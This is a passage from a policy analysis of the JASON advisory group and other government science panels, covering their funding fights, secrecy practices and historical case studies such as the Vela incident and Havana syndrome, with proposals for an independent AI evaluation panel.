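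Congress chose the acquisition office. The defence act for fiscal 2020, which became law in December 2019, required the Pentagon to make an arrangement with JASON, and the accompanying report called for it to resemble the earlier contracts. Congress also ordered new JASON assessments of electronic warfare programmes and of options for replacing the W78 nuclear warhead. In January 2020, shortly before the NNSA's contract was due to run out, the Pentagon extended MITRE's old contract by up to $10.4 million.

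But the Pentagon then requested no money for JASON in fiscal 2021. The House added $3 million for overheads to that year's defence act, but this only authorised the spending. Congress provides the money through separate appropriations acts. An agency that is required to keep a panel can still leave it out of its budget request, and someone in Congress then has to notice the omission every year.

In late 2020 the Pentagon invited nonprofits and federally funded research centres to compete for a new standing contract. MITRE was the only bidder. It won the contract in February 2021, with a $47 million ceiling and terms that let several agencies place orders, according to HigherGov.

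### Is JASON safe now?

It is still unclear whether the Pentagon has replaced the contract that was due to expire in August, but JASON's position looks better than it did in 2019.

| | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standing contract due to expire | 31 March 2019 | 27 August 2026, after an extension from 31 March |
| Management order due to expire | 30 April 2019 | 28 February 2027 |
| Replacement | Cancelled on 28 March 2019 | Sought in May 2026, outcome unclear |

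The gap between the two dates matters because an agency's order can continue after the contract behind it expires. In 2019 JASON had a month to find a new sponsor. This time it has six months, and the Pentagon's search for a new manager looks more like an ordinary renewal than an attempt to close the group. But unless the Pentagon has extended the old contract again or signed a new one, no agency has been able to order a new JASON study since 27 August.

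Demand seems to have held up. By the time of the HigherGov record, agencies had committed about 98 per cent of the money the contract allowed, or roughly $8.5 million a year. That compares with $6.6 million a year under the previous contract, though inflation may account for most of the difference.

It is also unclear which Pentagon office is in charge of JASON. The Pentagon's announcement of the 2021 contract, reprinted by Defense Daily, names the acquisition office, as Congress intended. HigherGov attributes both that contract and the 2026 management order to the research and engineering office, although another line in its record of the contract gives the acquisition office's old name. The attribution to research and engineering could be a database error. If it isn't, JASON may be back with the office that dropped it in 2019.

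### Boards whose members the government picks

The Pentagon's own science advisers have fared worse. In April 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the members of the Defense Science Board and several other panels. He wanted "fresh thinking to drive bold changes", according to a memo described in Raw Story's *'Bold changes': Pete Hegseth ousts more top Pentagon advisors*. The department also cited its new policy priorities (Druker 2025, *Hegseth dismisses Pentagon advisory committees*).

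In January 2026 Hegseth merged the Defense Science Board with the Defense Innovation Board, a group set up in 2016 that had included several business leaders. The Department of War (the administration's current name for the Defense Department) promised an end to "indecisive overlapping groups" in *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026). By May he had approved 33 members, whom the department said it had selected for their "disruptive mindset".

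A single board may well be more efficient than two. But the Innovation Board had held public meetings and the Science Board had met in private, and Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) couldn't establish which practice the new board would follow. The new board's meeting of 12 to 14 May was closed. Federal Register's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) says the members would spend those three days on the status of a missile test site at Kwajalein Atoll, in the Pacific. Congress had ordered that study in the defence act for fiscal 2025, which kept the work going, though without the people who would otherwise have done it.

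A February 2025 executive order led to the closure of many more committees across the government. *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, a *Nature* analysis reprinted in Scientific American, found that the health department had closed 77 advisory committees in 2025, compared with two in fiscal 2024. NASA closed six of its 11. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice* reported that the administration had eliminated about 160 committees of all kinds by November 2025.

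The White House told Riddle that the committees were "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective". Some probably were. Carrie Wolinetz, a former National Institutes of Health official who criticised the closures, agreed that committees can outlive their usefulness and that agencies should review them from time to time. But the responsible agencies had recommended keeping almost a third of the committees that the administration cut, so an agency's support was not enough to save a committee that the White House wanted to close.

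On 24 April 2026, an email sent on President Trump's behalf ended the appointments of the National Science Board's 22 members "effective immediately", according to OPB's *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing the National Science Foundation* (2026). The board should have been much safer, because Congress created it in 1950 to advise on science policy and oversee the National Science Foundation, and only Congress can dissolve it.

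The White House said that a 2021 Supreme Court decision raised constitutional doubts about members not confirmed by the Senate, and that it wanted to work with Congress to update the law. Jeff Powell, a law professor at Duke, told Michigan Public (2026) that if the decision did apply, dismissing the members didn't address the problem. Although only Congress could abolish the board, the President had been able to remove all its members, and in July the Union of Concerned Scientists had seen no news of a replacement board.

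Officials can also keep a committee but never call a meeting. In 2025 the leaders of the National Institutes of Health cut thousands of projects without convening a review board that Congress requires them to have. The board had helped their predecessors plan major changes.

Courts have enforced some of the Federal Advisory Committee Act's rules on openness and balance. After the health secretary fired all 17 members of a vaccine committee, a judge temporarily blocked his new appointments in March 2026, finding that they probably broke the requirement for balance. In January 2026 another court ruled against the Energy Department for setting up a secret climate panel outside the act, but by then the panel had produced its report.

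Some dismissed advisers have kept working without the government. Former members of a Census Bureau committee formed their own group and published recommendations. Members of a cleared panel couldn't do the same with classified work, because without a sponsor they would have no need-to-know and so no access to new material. They could also lose their clearances.

JASON seems to have escaped the closures. It works under a contract, so the order on advisory committees probably didn't apply to it.

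### What kept JASON alive

Having several customers helped JASON in 2019 because one of them was a large agency with studies to finish and the power to sign its own contract. The Energy Department, which includes the NNSA, became JASON's main source of money. Smaller customers probably could not have done this. An AI panel might have the NSA, the Commerce Department and the Department of Homeland Security as customers, but if all three paid through an NSA contract, the NSA could close the panel. To prevent that, a second agency would need its own contract, or at least the authority to take over the NSA's.

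Cooper's question made the decision public, and the NNSA made its offer 16 days later. Gordon-Hagerty told Congress that she valued JASON's reports, so she might have made the offer anyway. But Congress had its own reason to care, since it relied on JASON for advice about nuclear weapons. Legislators are less likely to defend a panel whose reports they never see.

The law then gave JASON a more secure arrangement than the NNSA's eight-month contract could. Legal protection worked better for JASON than for the National Science Board, partly because the President couldn't dismiss JASON's members by email. Even so, the law didn't make the Pentagon request funding for JASON. A law for an AI panel could provide several years of funding and require, say, six months' notice before an agency ended the contract.

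All of these protections may depend on how senior the displeased official is. In 2002 the office above DARPA wanted to keep JASON, and in 2019 Congress and another agency could step in after an under secretary let its contract end. Nobody in the executive branch could overrule Nixon, or the White House in 2025 and 2026. As far as is publicly known, JASON has never had to survive a President who wanted it closed. An AI panel might have to, because the testing it reviewed would rest on the President's own order.

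A panel can also survive by softening its criticism. JASON kept control of its membership in 2002, but outsiders can't tell whether its reports grew more cautious afterwards, because most are secret. The 2019 emails between Griffin's office and the contracting officials would show whether a particular report had annoyed someone. A better test would be whether sponsors commissioned more studies after JASON told them a project wouldn't work, and whether its criticism softened after 2002 or 2019. Congress's auditors could start with the Pentagon's yearly summaries of JASON's work, but they would need clearances to read the reports themselves.

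## Does secret advice change decisions, and who decides what is published?

A panel is worth maintaining only if it sometimes changes officials' decisions. Whether JASON has done so is hard to establish. According to Finkbeiner, most of the group's reports disappear into classified programmes or get lost in the government's decision-making, and sponsors will discuss its influence only in generalities.

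In four cases, enough has become public to compare JASON's advice with what the government did next. Documents from the time are more reliable than memories, especially those of people who helped give the advice. It is also easy to credit a panel with a decision officials would have made anyway.

### Nuclear weapons in Vietnam

In spring 1966, a scientist heard a senior Pentagon official suggest using an occasional nuclear weapon in Vietnam to keep the enemy guessing. Four Jasons, including the physicists Freeman Dyson and Steven Weinberg, couldn't tell whether the official was serious. Tannenwald (2003) writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Vietnam War* that they got the Defense Department's permission to study the idea. Seymour Deitchman, who worked with JASON that summer at the Institute for Defense Analyses, thought the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, or one of his assistants might have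 raised the question. Deitchman recalled in *An Insider’s Account* that military planners often talked about using "a few nukes" to close the mountain passes through which North Vietnam sent supplies into Laos.

Four people spent a total of three months' work on *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* (Dyson, Gomer and colleagues, 1967). The study accepted that bridges and airfields would make good nuclear targets. But enemy troops moved in small groups under forest cover, and the main difficulty was finding them. In one army exercise, a reconnaissance plane made eight flights over targets such as infantry companies and missile sites without spotting any. War games had made nuclear weapons look more useful because they simulated short campaigns in which large forces fought intense battles within a few days. Dyson and colleagues expected a longer game to end in stalemate after the enemy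 retreated into the forest.

According to the JASON report "Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia", nuclear explosions could block a forest trail by knocking down trees, but only once. The report's guess was that one man could clear ten feet of trail a day. At that rate, 50,000 men could clear about 95 miles a day and reopen a substantial part of the network within a month or two. A nuclear version of the existing bombing campaign against North Vietnam would need about 3,000 weapons a year.

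The enemy might also get nuclear weapons from the Soviet Union or China and retaliate. American forces were much easier to hit because they were concentrated at 14 bases. A co-ordinated attack with about 100 ten-kiloton weapons, each somewhat smaller than the Hiroshima bomb, would essentially destroy their ability to fight. Even one explosion at each of three bases could kill about 5,000 Americans. That equalled a year's "casualties" in the war at the time, a term the study may have used for deaths alone or for deaths and injuries together.

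It is hard to find evidence that the nuclear study changed anyone's mind. Deitchman remembered McNamara saying that he had already read JASON's report on the summer's work, and then asking mainly about a different part of it. McNamara later told Tannenwald that he didn't remember the nuclear study. He said he wouldn't have needed it, because he and his assistant John McNaughton already opposed using nuclear weapons. Dyson and his colleagues described their result as confirming the "generally held opinion".

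Other participants remembered a larger effect. Gordon MacDonald, an executive at the Institute for Defense Analyses, said decades later that the study had strongly influenced McNamara and President Johnson. Deitchman heard no more talk of nuclear weapons after he returned to the Pentagon in autumn 1966, and inferred that the study "had the desired effect". POGO repeated Deitchman's recollection in 2019.

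Talk of using nuclear weapons in Vietnam continued in January 1968, when at least 15,000 North Vietnamese troops were besieging 6,000 US Marines at Khe Sanh. Milonopoulos (2018), in *How Close Did the United States Actually Get to Using Nuclear Weapons*, used declassified cables to trace Fracture Jaw, a secret military plan to use tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam. By 7 February the American commander in the Pacific thought the plan was detailed enough to carry out. He stopped the work five days later, after Senator Eugene McCarthy had spoken publicly about demands for nuclear weapons and President Johnson had angrily ordered the planning to stop. None of the cables Milonopoulos quotes mentions the JASON study.

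A planner could have accepted the study and still worked on Fracture Jaw, because the study acknowledged that nuclear weapons would be effective against large concentrations of troops. General William Westmoreland, who commanded US forces in Vietnam, wanted them available against "massed forces". The study may have discouraged some casual talk of using nuclear weapons in 1966, but there is much better evidence that publicity stopped the planning in 1968.

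### The sensor barrier

McNamara was interested in one part of the summer's work, the electronic barrier against North Vietnamese troops and supplies moving south. JASON worked out the layout of the Ho Chi Minh trail, the network of routes through Laos. The plan was to scatter sensors along the trail and send aircraft to attack whatever the sensors detected.

McNamara liked the idea of a barrier. In September 1966 he flew to Cape Cod to discuss with some of the Jasons how the enemy might respond. According to Deitchman, they told him the barrier had about a one in twenty chance of success, and he decided to go ahead anyway because the bombing didn't seem to be working.

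This is the clearest case of influence among the four. The Pentagon Papers, the department's secret history of the war, describe the proposal, and the military built part of the barrier. Marines used its sensors to find enemy positions around Khe Sanh. Deitchman thought the sensors were very important in ending the siege, but he had helped design the barrier, and B-52s also dropped more than 100,000 tons of explosives there.

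People disagree about how much of the design was JASON's. Dyson later attributed the work to a separate group, JASON East, but Deitchman remembered inventing the basic scheme with five Jasons in one afternoon.

JASON also examined whether the bombing and the wider strategy of attrition were working. It told McNaughton that the figures for enemy casualties and infiltration were too uncertain for him to know whether he had a winning strategy. Deitchman remembered that McNaughton saw this as a failure of the study because it hadn't proved that his strategy worked. The bombing campaign continued until 1968. Officials did much less with advice that cast doubt on what they were already doing than with the advice that gave them something new to try, which they had adopted.

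Members were harassed for this when their work became public. Someone burned down MacDonald's garage, and protesters called Richard Garwin a "baby killer". Some members left the group. Weinberg had wanted nothing to do with the war, but the nuclear study's title and its authors' names became known while its contents were still secret. In a commentary published by the Nautilus Institute, he wrote that this had made JASON look more sinister than it was, and that he couldn't explain what was in the report.

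Members of an AI panel could be in the same position. If they told the NSA that its benchmark was unsound and the agency used it anyway, critics might blame them for the benchmark. They couldn't reply without revealing what they had advised.

### What small nuclear tests could teach

In 1995 the United States was negotiating a treaty to ban nuclear tests, and officials disagreed about whether to allow very small ones. JASON examined whether such tests would add much to the government's confidence in its existing weapons.

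In the first stage of a modern warhead, called the primary, chemical explosives compress a plutonium core and start a nuclear reaction. A little gas in the core then undergoes fusion, which "boosts" the reaction enough to set off the larger second stage. If aging parts cause the boosting to fail, the weapon may not work. *Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995) considered what tests of different sizes could reveal.

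| Explosive yield, in TNT | What a test could show | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Under 4 pounds | Whether an accidental detonation could start a nuclear reaction | It requires drastic changes to the primary, and the existing weapons don't need rechecking |
| Up to 100 tons | Part of what happens before boosting | The result could be misleading |
| About 500 tons | Whether boosting starts properly | The tests would have to continue indefinitely, so the treaty would no longer be a ban |
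| Over 10,000 tons | Whether a repair to a very serious fault works | The country would have to withdraw from the treaty |

So the government would learn little from the smallest tests, and the more useful ones were incompatible with a permanent ban. Drell and colleagues thought it would be better to monitor ageing parts and give the weapons a greater margin for error, for example by replacing the boost gas more often. If a fault was serious enough to require a large test, the government could withdraw from the treaty under its standard withdrawal clause and conduct one.

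Drell and colleagues dated their public summary 3 August 1995, and officials cleared it for release the next day. On 11 August, Clinton said he would seek a "true zero yield" treaty (*Remarks Announcing a Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban*, 1995). According to the Los Angeles Times (1995), his decision settled months of argument within the administration and ended American support for allowing the four-pound tests. The Independent reported he had overruled his Pentagon advisers.

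The decision closely matches the study in timing and content, which is better evidence of influence than anyone has produced for the Vietnam nuclear study. But Clinton had promised in January to press harder for a permanent ban, and might have reached the same decision without JASON. The study may have mattered most as an answer to officials who said the country needed small tests. Finkbeiner's account that the study allowed Clinton to sign the treaty is plausible, but these documents don't fully support it. Clinton signed the treaty in 1996, and the Senate rejected it three years later.

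Because the summary was public, opponents of the treaty could also use it. The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* cited JASON's view that checking for very small tests would require on-site inspections. JASON had made this remark about a treaty that permitted very small tests, and had added that it hadn't studied monitoring in detail. Readers can check the passage and judge whether Heritage used it fairly. Five years later, as the debate continued, Richards, Drell and colleagues (2000) reprinted the JASON conclusions in *White Paper on the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

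### The replacement warhead

President George W. Bush's administration wanted to replace some older nuclear warheads with a new design, the Reliable Replacement Warhead. The weapons laboratories feared that repeated repairs would make the old warheads less dependable, and they hoped to certify the new one without a nuclear test.

JASON's work weakened the case for the new design. In 2006 the group reviewed evidence that the plutonium cores of existing weapons would last for many decades, which made replacing them less urgent. The next year it concluded that the laboratories needed to do more work before they could be sure of certifying the new warhead without a test. Congress refused to fund the programme for fiscal 2008, and the Obama administration ended it in 2009.

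Finkbeiner wrote that one of JASON's studies "helped to doom" the warhead. That seems fair, though the sequence of events doesn't show how much the study helped. Members of Congress also wanted a new nuclear strategy before they paid for a new weapon, and some would probably have opposed the warhead whatever JASON said. Still, the findings went beyond the agency that wanted the programme and reached the people who controlled its budget.

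### Who may read the report

JASON's sponsor can circulate, publish or withhold a report, but can't publish anything still classified. JASON's Vietnam-era study of nuclear weapons stayed secret for more than 35 years. The Pentagon took 19 years to answer the Nautilus Institute's request for it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*, and even then withheld some passages. In March 2003, just after the institute released the study, a senator used it to argue against the first use of nuclear weapons (Congressional Record, 2003). Had the study been public during the war, Congress could have used it to question officials about Khe Sanh.

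Secrecy can also keep a useful technique from people outside the government. Atmospheric turbulence blurs a telescope's view. Astronomers can correct for this with a mirror that changes shape many times a second, but they need a bright star near their target to measure the distortion, and usually there isn't one. In 1982 the physicist William Happer suggested to his JASON colleagues that a laser could create an artificial "guide star" by making sodium atoms glow about 90 kilometres up. The military wanted sharper pictures of satellites and a way to aim laser weapons through the atmosphere.

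Two French astronomers published a similar idea in 1985, but the American work remained classified until 1991. The government may have had good reason to hide how well its equipment worked, but the basic idea was already public. Civilian astronomers had to wait six more years to learn what the military had tried.

An agency can withhold a report even if nothing in it is classified. The Agriculture Department refused to release a 2016 JASON study, "New Techniques for Evaluating Crop Production", and in April 2019 the refusal was under appeal, Aftergood reported. The department relied on the "deliberative process" privilege, which protects advice that officials receive before making a decision. *Congress Members Speak Up for JASONs* (Aftergood, 2019) reports that DARPA turned down an appeal for another unclassified 2016 study, "Counterspace", citing the same privilege and saying the report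 contained information covered by arms export controls.

DARPA's second reason is easier to understand, because a study of threats to satellites could contain details that would help an attacker. The deliberative privilege doesn't suit either report well. It mainly protects opinions and recommendations, and agencies are supposed to release any facts they can reasonably separate from them. Some of JASON's technical judgements are opinions, but an entire report on measuring crops very likely contains some facts that the department could release. The privilege lasts 25 years, so the department could rely on it until 2041.

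Congress could have asked for the report once the Agriculture Department's refusal became news, because the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act don't allow agencies to withhold records from Congress. But members can only ask for reports they know exist. In their May 2019 letter defending JASON, legislators said they had long relied on its advice about nuclear weapons, space and emerging technologies, though they could only have relied on the advice that reached them.

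### When a summary and a secret report seem to differ

People may still disagree about what a panel said after its summary is published. In 2009 JASON studied programmes to extend the lives of existing warheads. It reported in its unclassified summary that methods like those already in use could keep the warheads in service for decades with no expected loss of confidence in them. This finding weakened the case of those who still wanted a new design.

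The NNSA accepted JASON's recommendations but said that some findings in the summary gave a different impression without the full classified report. The agency may have been right, since a short summary can leave out conditions that matter to engineers. Or it may have disliked the main conclusion and used the comment to soften it. The public couldn't check whether the summary or the agency's comment was more accurate, because the full report was classified.

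The same argument could easily arise over AI. A panel might report publicly that the NSA's benchmark "reliably ranks models by their cyber capabilities", but add in a classified annex that this holds only for attacks on small networks. A company whose model scored badly would want to know about that limit. The panel could avoid some of these arguments by including important limits in the public sentence and having the same members approve both the public and classified versions.

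### The case for keeping advice private

An agency director who suspects that a programme is failing takes a risk by asking outsiders to review it. If she knows that their report will go straight to Congress and the newspapers, she may ask an easier question or not ask at all. A private report lets her learn how serious the problems are and fix them. The Jasons can also be blunter with one official than they might be in public, where an opponent could quote a single harsh sentence.

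But the same arrangement lets her choose what everyone else sees. She could publish a favourable report and withhold an unfavourable one, or announce that independent scientists had reviewed the programme without mentioning their conclusions. Officials cleared the 1995 summary in a day, when the President was about to make a decision that it supported. The quick clearance doesn't prove favouritism, since the summary was written for public release. The public version of the 2009 study also came out despite the NNSA's reservations. Nobody outside the agencies knows how many unwelcome reports have been withheld.

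Keeping advice private is most useful before the official decides what to do, and harder to defend afterwards, particularly if she has ignored a warning. An AI panel could give the NSA a private report and, say, 90 days to correct the benchmark. The congressional intelligence committees would then receive the full report and the agency's response, and the public would get a summary written by the panel. If the agency had fixed the problem, the panel could say so in the summary. A director who wanted to improve the benchmark would lose little under this rule, but she would have less reason to commission the review if she wanted to hide the benchmark's faults.

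### Records that would measure influence

Congress already receives a yearly summary of JASON's studies and spending, but the summary doesn't have to cover how anyone used the studies. JASON could ask every sponsor to respond in writing to each report and keep the responses, although it would need the sponsors' co-operation and secure storage.

The most useful record would be one the official makes before the study begins, stating the decision she expects to make and her reasons. After reading the report, she would record her decision again, along with any other advice that had influenced her. If McNamara had done this in 1966, historians wouldn't have to rely on what Deitchman remembered 37 years later. They might find that the nuclear study confirmed McNamara's view while the barrier study changed his plans.

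Officials could still write a misleading account, so the record should include dated drafts and budget requests from before and after the report. An auditor with the right clearances could check a sample of these accounts against what the agency did. The sample would need to include studies that sponsors ignored as well as those they cite as successes. For each unpublished report, the agency would state why it remains unpublished and when it will reconsider publishing it.

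These records would cost little compared with the study itself, and an AI panel could start keeping them with its first review.

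## Were the panels right? Three cases that can be checked

If a panel's advice is wrong, an official who follows it may end up worse off than one who ignores it. Independence lets panel members say what they think, but it doesn't make them good judges. Outsiders can rarely compare a secret finding with what turned out to be true.

Enough information is now public to try to check the panels' conclusions in three cases. The cases concern a flash of light over the southern oceans in 1979, a series of illnesses among American diplomats, and JASON's 2017 report on AI.

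### A double flash in 1979

Early on 22 September 1979, the American satellite Vela 6911 recorded two flashes of light about a twentieth of a second apart, from somewhere around the South Atlantic or Indian Ocean. A nuclear explosion in the air produces this pattern. The fireball brightens as it expands, dims as its surface cools and hides the hotter gas inside, and brightens again when the surface becomes transparent. *The Vela Incident* (2006), the National Security Archive's guide to the declassified studies, reports that Vela satellites had recorded 41 double flashes before, and that other evidence had confirmed a nuclear explosion every time.

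The main suspects were South Africa and Israel. *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) explains that a confirmed Israeli test would have been very awkward for President Carter. He had just negotiated a peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, and American law might have required sanctions.

The CIA first consulted three outside scientists, who found the signals "consistent with detection of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere", according to *Memorandum for the Files* (1979). One of them, Richard Garwin, said it was too soon to tell but he would bet two to one on an explosion.

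Frank Press, the President's science adviser, then appointed a panel of eight. Its chairman was Jack Ruina, an MIT engineer who had once run the Pentagon agency that funded JASON. The members included Garwin and Wolfgang Panofsky, both Jasons, and the Nobel laureate Luis Alvarez. The *Nuclear Explosion Panel Charter* told them to look for a natural cause or a technical malfunction, and to review any data that might corroborate the signal. They first met on 1 and 2 November. A week later, a White House *Evening Report* (1979) described them as already "somewhat skeptical" that there had been an explosion.

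The panel's main argument came from the satellite's two light sensors, one more sensitive than the other. If the first sensor reads 20 when the second reads 10, the second should read 10 again whenever the first returns to 20. The readings had followed this pattern in 12 earlier nuclear explosions, and they followed it in the first flash of 22 September, but not in the second. The mismatch suggested that the light came from something close to the satellite, which the two sensors would view from slightly different angles.

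In its May 1980 report, the panel concluded that the signal was "probably not from a nuclear explosion", though it couldn't rule one out. It proposed that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off debris, which reflected sunlight into the sensors. Vela satellites had recorded perhaps a hundred other unexplained signals, known as the "zoo", and a few had some features of a nuclear flash. Air Force planes had searched for fallout and found none.

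Many government scientists disagreed with the panel. The CIA had put the probability of a test at 90 per cent or more, and studies at the Los Alamos and Sandia weapons laboratories also pointed to an explosion. The Naval Research Laboratory found underwater sounds that appeared to come from a nuclear test near the Prince Edward Islands, south-east of South Africa. Jack Varona, a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency, called the panel's report a "whitewash".

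Some of the arguments against the panel were weaker than they seemed. SRI International, a contractor, calculated that two passing meteoroids would produce such a signal once in a billion years. But the panel had proposed that debris from a single collision caused the signal, and SRI hadn't had time to reach a firm conclusion about other meteoroid scenarios.

### What later analysis found

*The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (Wright and De Geer, 2017) reexamined the declassified studies and found a gap in the panel's comparison. From July 1972 to March 1978, a memory fault made the satellite lose the second half of each recording. The satellite hadn't fully recorded a confirmed explosion for seven years, so nobody knew how its ageing sensors would respond to a real second flash. The panel's report didn't mention the fault, although secrecy rules may have prevented it from doing so.

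Press (1980), in *Possible South Atlantic Nuclear Explosion*, told the CIA's director that the weapons laboratories had no physical explanation for the mismatch between the sensors. A Sandia report from the previous month had suggested one. The sensors normally cancel out background light, such as sunlight reflected from the Earth, but stop once a flash triggers them. The background can then appear in the recording, usually after about 100 milliseconds. In tests after the event, it sometimes appeared within 10 or 20 milliseconds, early enough to distort a second flash that peaked at 53 milliseconds. The panel had considered a background problem and thought it unlikely, but did not explain why.

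Wright and De Geer also found the meteoroid explanation harder to believe. When something hits a solar panel at several kilometres a second, most of the debris flies straight out from the panel, which on this satellite would have carried it away from the sensors' view. They concluded that the satellite had probably seen a small nuclear explosion.

A companion paper, *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (De Geer and Wright, 2018), added evidence from underwater sounds and from traces of radioactive iodine in Australian sheep. The iodine decays within weeks, so it pointed to a recent release. The panel had known about the sheep findings and dismissed them. Panofsky remembered an unshielded detector that passers-by could set off. He had apparently confused it with the shielded one that measured the sheep thyroids, according to a passage from the 2018 paper that Garwin copied into his notes,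 *More from a Ruina-panel Member* (2019).

The public evidence now favours an explosion, so the panel was probably wrong. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Wright and De Geer worked partly from censored documents and no government has admitted to a test. Cohen and Burr's *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery* reports on a 2019 conference at which Richard Muller, the panel's youngest member, still put the likelihood of an explosion "as close to zero as it gets". He and De Geer also disagreed about how often the satellites had recorded false double flashes, which the government could settle by releasing the recordings.

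### How good scientists might have got it wrong

Several former officials at the conference suspected political influence. Alden Mullins, who had worked at a weapons laboratory, remembered Ruina telling him in 1985 that Ruina's job was "to see if there was any other explanation than a nuclear explosion". Muller replied that this glib remark didn't represent the panel's view, and he found the idea of pressure insulting. Garwin wrote that he and the members he knew well would have resigned rather than slant their findings.

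The panel members may all have been sincere. The first two tasks in their charter were to look for explanations other than an explosion, and a group that spends its time on that may well come to find one convincing. The official who writes the question can steer a panel this way without putting any pressure on its members.

The panel also seems to have compared the two explanations badly. An odd reading is evidence against an explosion only if something else was more likely to produce it. The panel showed that the second flash was unusual for an explosion, but it never worked out in detail whether a meteoroid could produce both flashes. According to Mullins, Ruina admitted he had thought the meteoroid unlikely too. Mullins asked why the panel hadn't listed the possible causes with probabilities that added up to one, which would have exposed the weakness in the comparison.

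Access was another problem. Garwin recalled that only some members had extensive clearances for intelligence satellites. Berman (2019), in *The VELA Incident*, recalled that Press himself had brought in the Naval Research Laboratory's research director, yet the laboratory's 300-page report reached the White House on 30 June 1980, more than a month after the panel had finished its own. Berman's team briefed the panel that December, and the panel wrote a supplementary report, but neither that report nor the laboratory's was public by 2020.

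Garwin wanted to read the Navy report but couldn't, because members of a temporary panel usually lose their need-to-know when they submit their findings. He wrote in 2019 that if he could see the report, he "might well recognize" the event as a nuclear explosion. If a model that an AI panel had judged harmless later broke into a real network, the panel's members would be the obvious people to work out what the test had missed, but they might no longer be allowed to look at the test.

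### Crickets in Havana

From late 2016, American diplomats in Cuba reported strange sounds followed by headaches, dizziness and trouble concentrating. These symptoms became known as Havana syndrome. The State Department asked JASON for a quick review, which JASON finished in November 2018. The review stayed secret until BuzzFeed News obtained a copy under the Freedom of Information Act.

The State Department asked JASON what might have caused the sounds and other sensations, and how to protect people at home. According to *Acoustic Signals and Physiological Effects on U.S. Diplomats in Cuba* (2018), JASON's members had two days of briefings, a set of recordings, medical data that included a published study of 21 patients, and an interview with one embassy employee.

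That employee had filmed the sound on a phone. The sound seemed to stop when the back door closed, as a noise from outside would. The phone also recorded it at roughly the same level as the employee's voice. Some people suspected that radio waves were creating a false sound, but the waves would have had to produce similar volumes in a phone's circuits and in a person's head, which would be a strange coincidence.

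The members compared the recordings with the sounds of machines and insects. Once they allowed for echoes in the room, the best match was the Indies short-tailed cricket. They thought a worn pump or a machine for settling concrete was also possible. They had high confidence that pulses of radio waves or ultrasound had not produced the recorded signal.

JASON accepted that the patients' suffering was real, but found no plausible single source of energy that could explain both the recordings and the illnesses. Only one recording coincided with the start of someone's symptoms. JASON couldn't rule out that an adversary had used the sounds to hide a different kind of attack. It didn't conclude that crickets had made anyone ill, although *Is the Havana Syndrome Real?*, in The National Interest, said the report had blamed crickets for the injuries.

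The finding about the sounds has held up well. In early 2019 the biologist Alexander Stubbs and a colleague identified the same cricket in a recording released by the Associated Press. The check isn't fully independent, because Stubbs had also helped JASON with its work on the insects.

In 2020, a National Academies committee judged that pulsed radio-frequency energy was the most plausible explanation for some of the cases. This appeared to contradict JASON, but the committee was trying to explain the illnesses, not the recordings. It also couldn't see much of the government's evidence, partly because of classification. JASON returned to the subject in 2021 and found no compelling evidence that anyone had attacked the diplomats with radio waves or another energy weapon.

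The intelligence agencies then convened their own panel with access to classified material. The IC Experts Panel's *Anomalous Health Incidents: Analysis of Potential Causal Mechanisms* (2022) examined what could have caused the symptoms. In the summary published by ODNI, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, the panel called the symptoms "genuine and compelling". It had interviewed patients and their doctors, and a few blood samples showed brief signs of injury to nerve cells. The panel thought pulsed electromagnetic energy could plausibly explain the central features of some cases. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, led the Academies' committee and helped lead this panel, so the two findings are not fully independent.

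The agencies themselves considered the further question of whether a foreign adversary was responsible. In March 2023 most of them judged this "very unlikely". In a January 2025 update, five of seven still held that view. The other two had become more open to the possibility that a foreign government had developed a suitable weapon, and one of those two thought a foreign government might have used such a weapon.

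| Who | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| JASON, 2018 | What made the sounds? | Probably crickets |
| National Academies, 2020 | What could explain the illnesses? | Most plausibly pulsed radio waves, in some cases |
| JASON, 2021 | Is there evidence of an energy weapon? | Nothing compelling |
| Intelligence panel, 2022 | Which mechanisms could cause the symptoms? | Pulsed electromagnetic energy, among others |
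| Intelligence agencies, 2023 and 2025 | Was a foreign adversary responsible? | Very unlikely, according to most |

These answers conflict less than the headlines did. Crickets could have made the sounds even if something else made people ill, and a weapon could be physically possible even if nobody has used one. A real disagreement remains over how seriously to take the radio-wave theory when there is so little direct evidence of a weapon. Until the cause of the illnesses is known, only JASON's answer about the sounds can be checked, and it looks right.

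An official could have quoted whichever panel supported her view. The same could happen with AI. One group might find that a model is capable of a serious cyberattack and another that nobody has used it for one, and both could be correct.

### JASON on AI in 2017

JASON's report on AI, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*, is easier to check because the report and much of what AI can now do are public. The report, sponsored by the Pentagon's research and engineering office, distinguishes ordinary AI, which handles specific tasks, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any task a person can.

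The members saw no military AI programmes. All their briefings were unclassified and most came from academics, according to Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*. The case is therefore evidence of how well JASON judged a fast-moving field, but not of what its clearances added.

JASON got several important things right. It recognised that the "broad and unforeseen successes" of neural networks since 2010 had changed the field, and it expected AI to become part of most future military systems. It also saw that these networks would be hard to trust. The Federation of American Scientists quoted its description of them as "almost unknowably intricate", with failures that people had little intuition for. JASON doubted that engineers could check them with the methods they use for ordinary software. The British institute's trouble with models during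 its cyber tests is an example of this problem.

Its forecast that self-driving military vehicles would take at least ten years of hard work also looks sensible. Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week, but California barred them from freeways in November 2026 after several entered a construction closure, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

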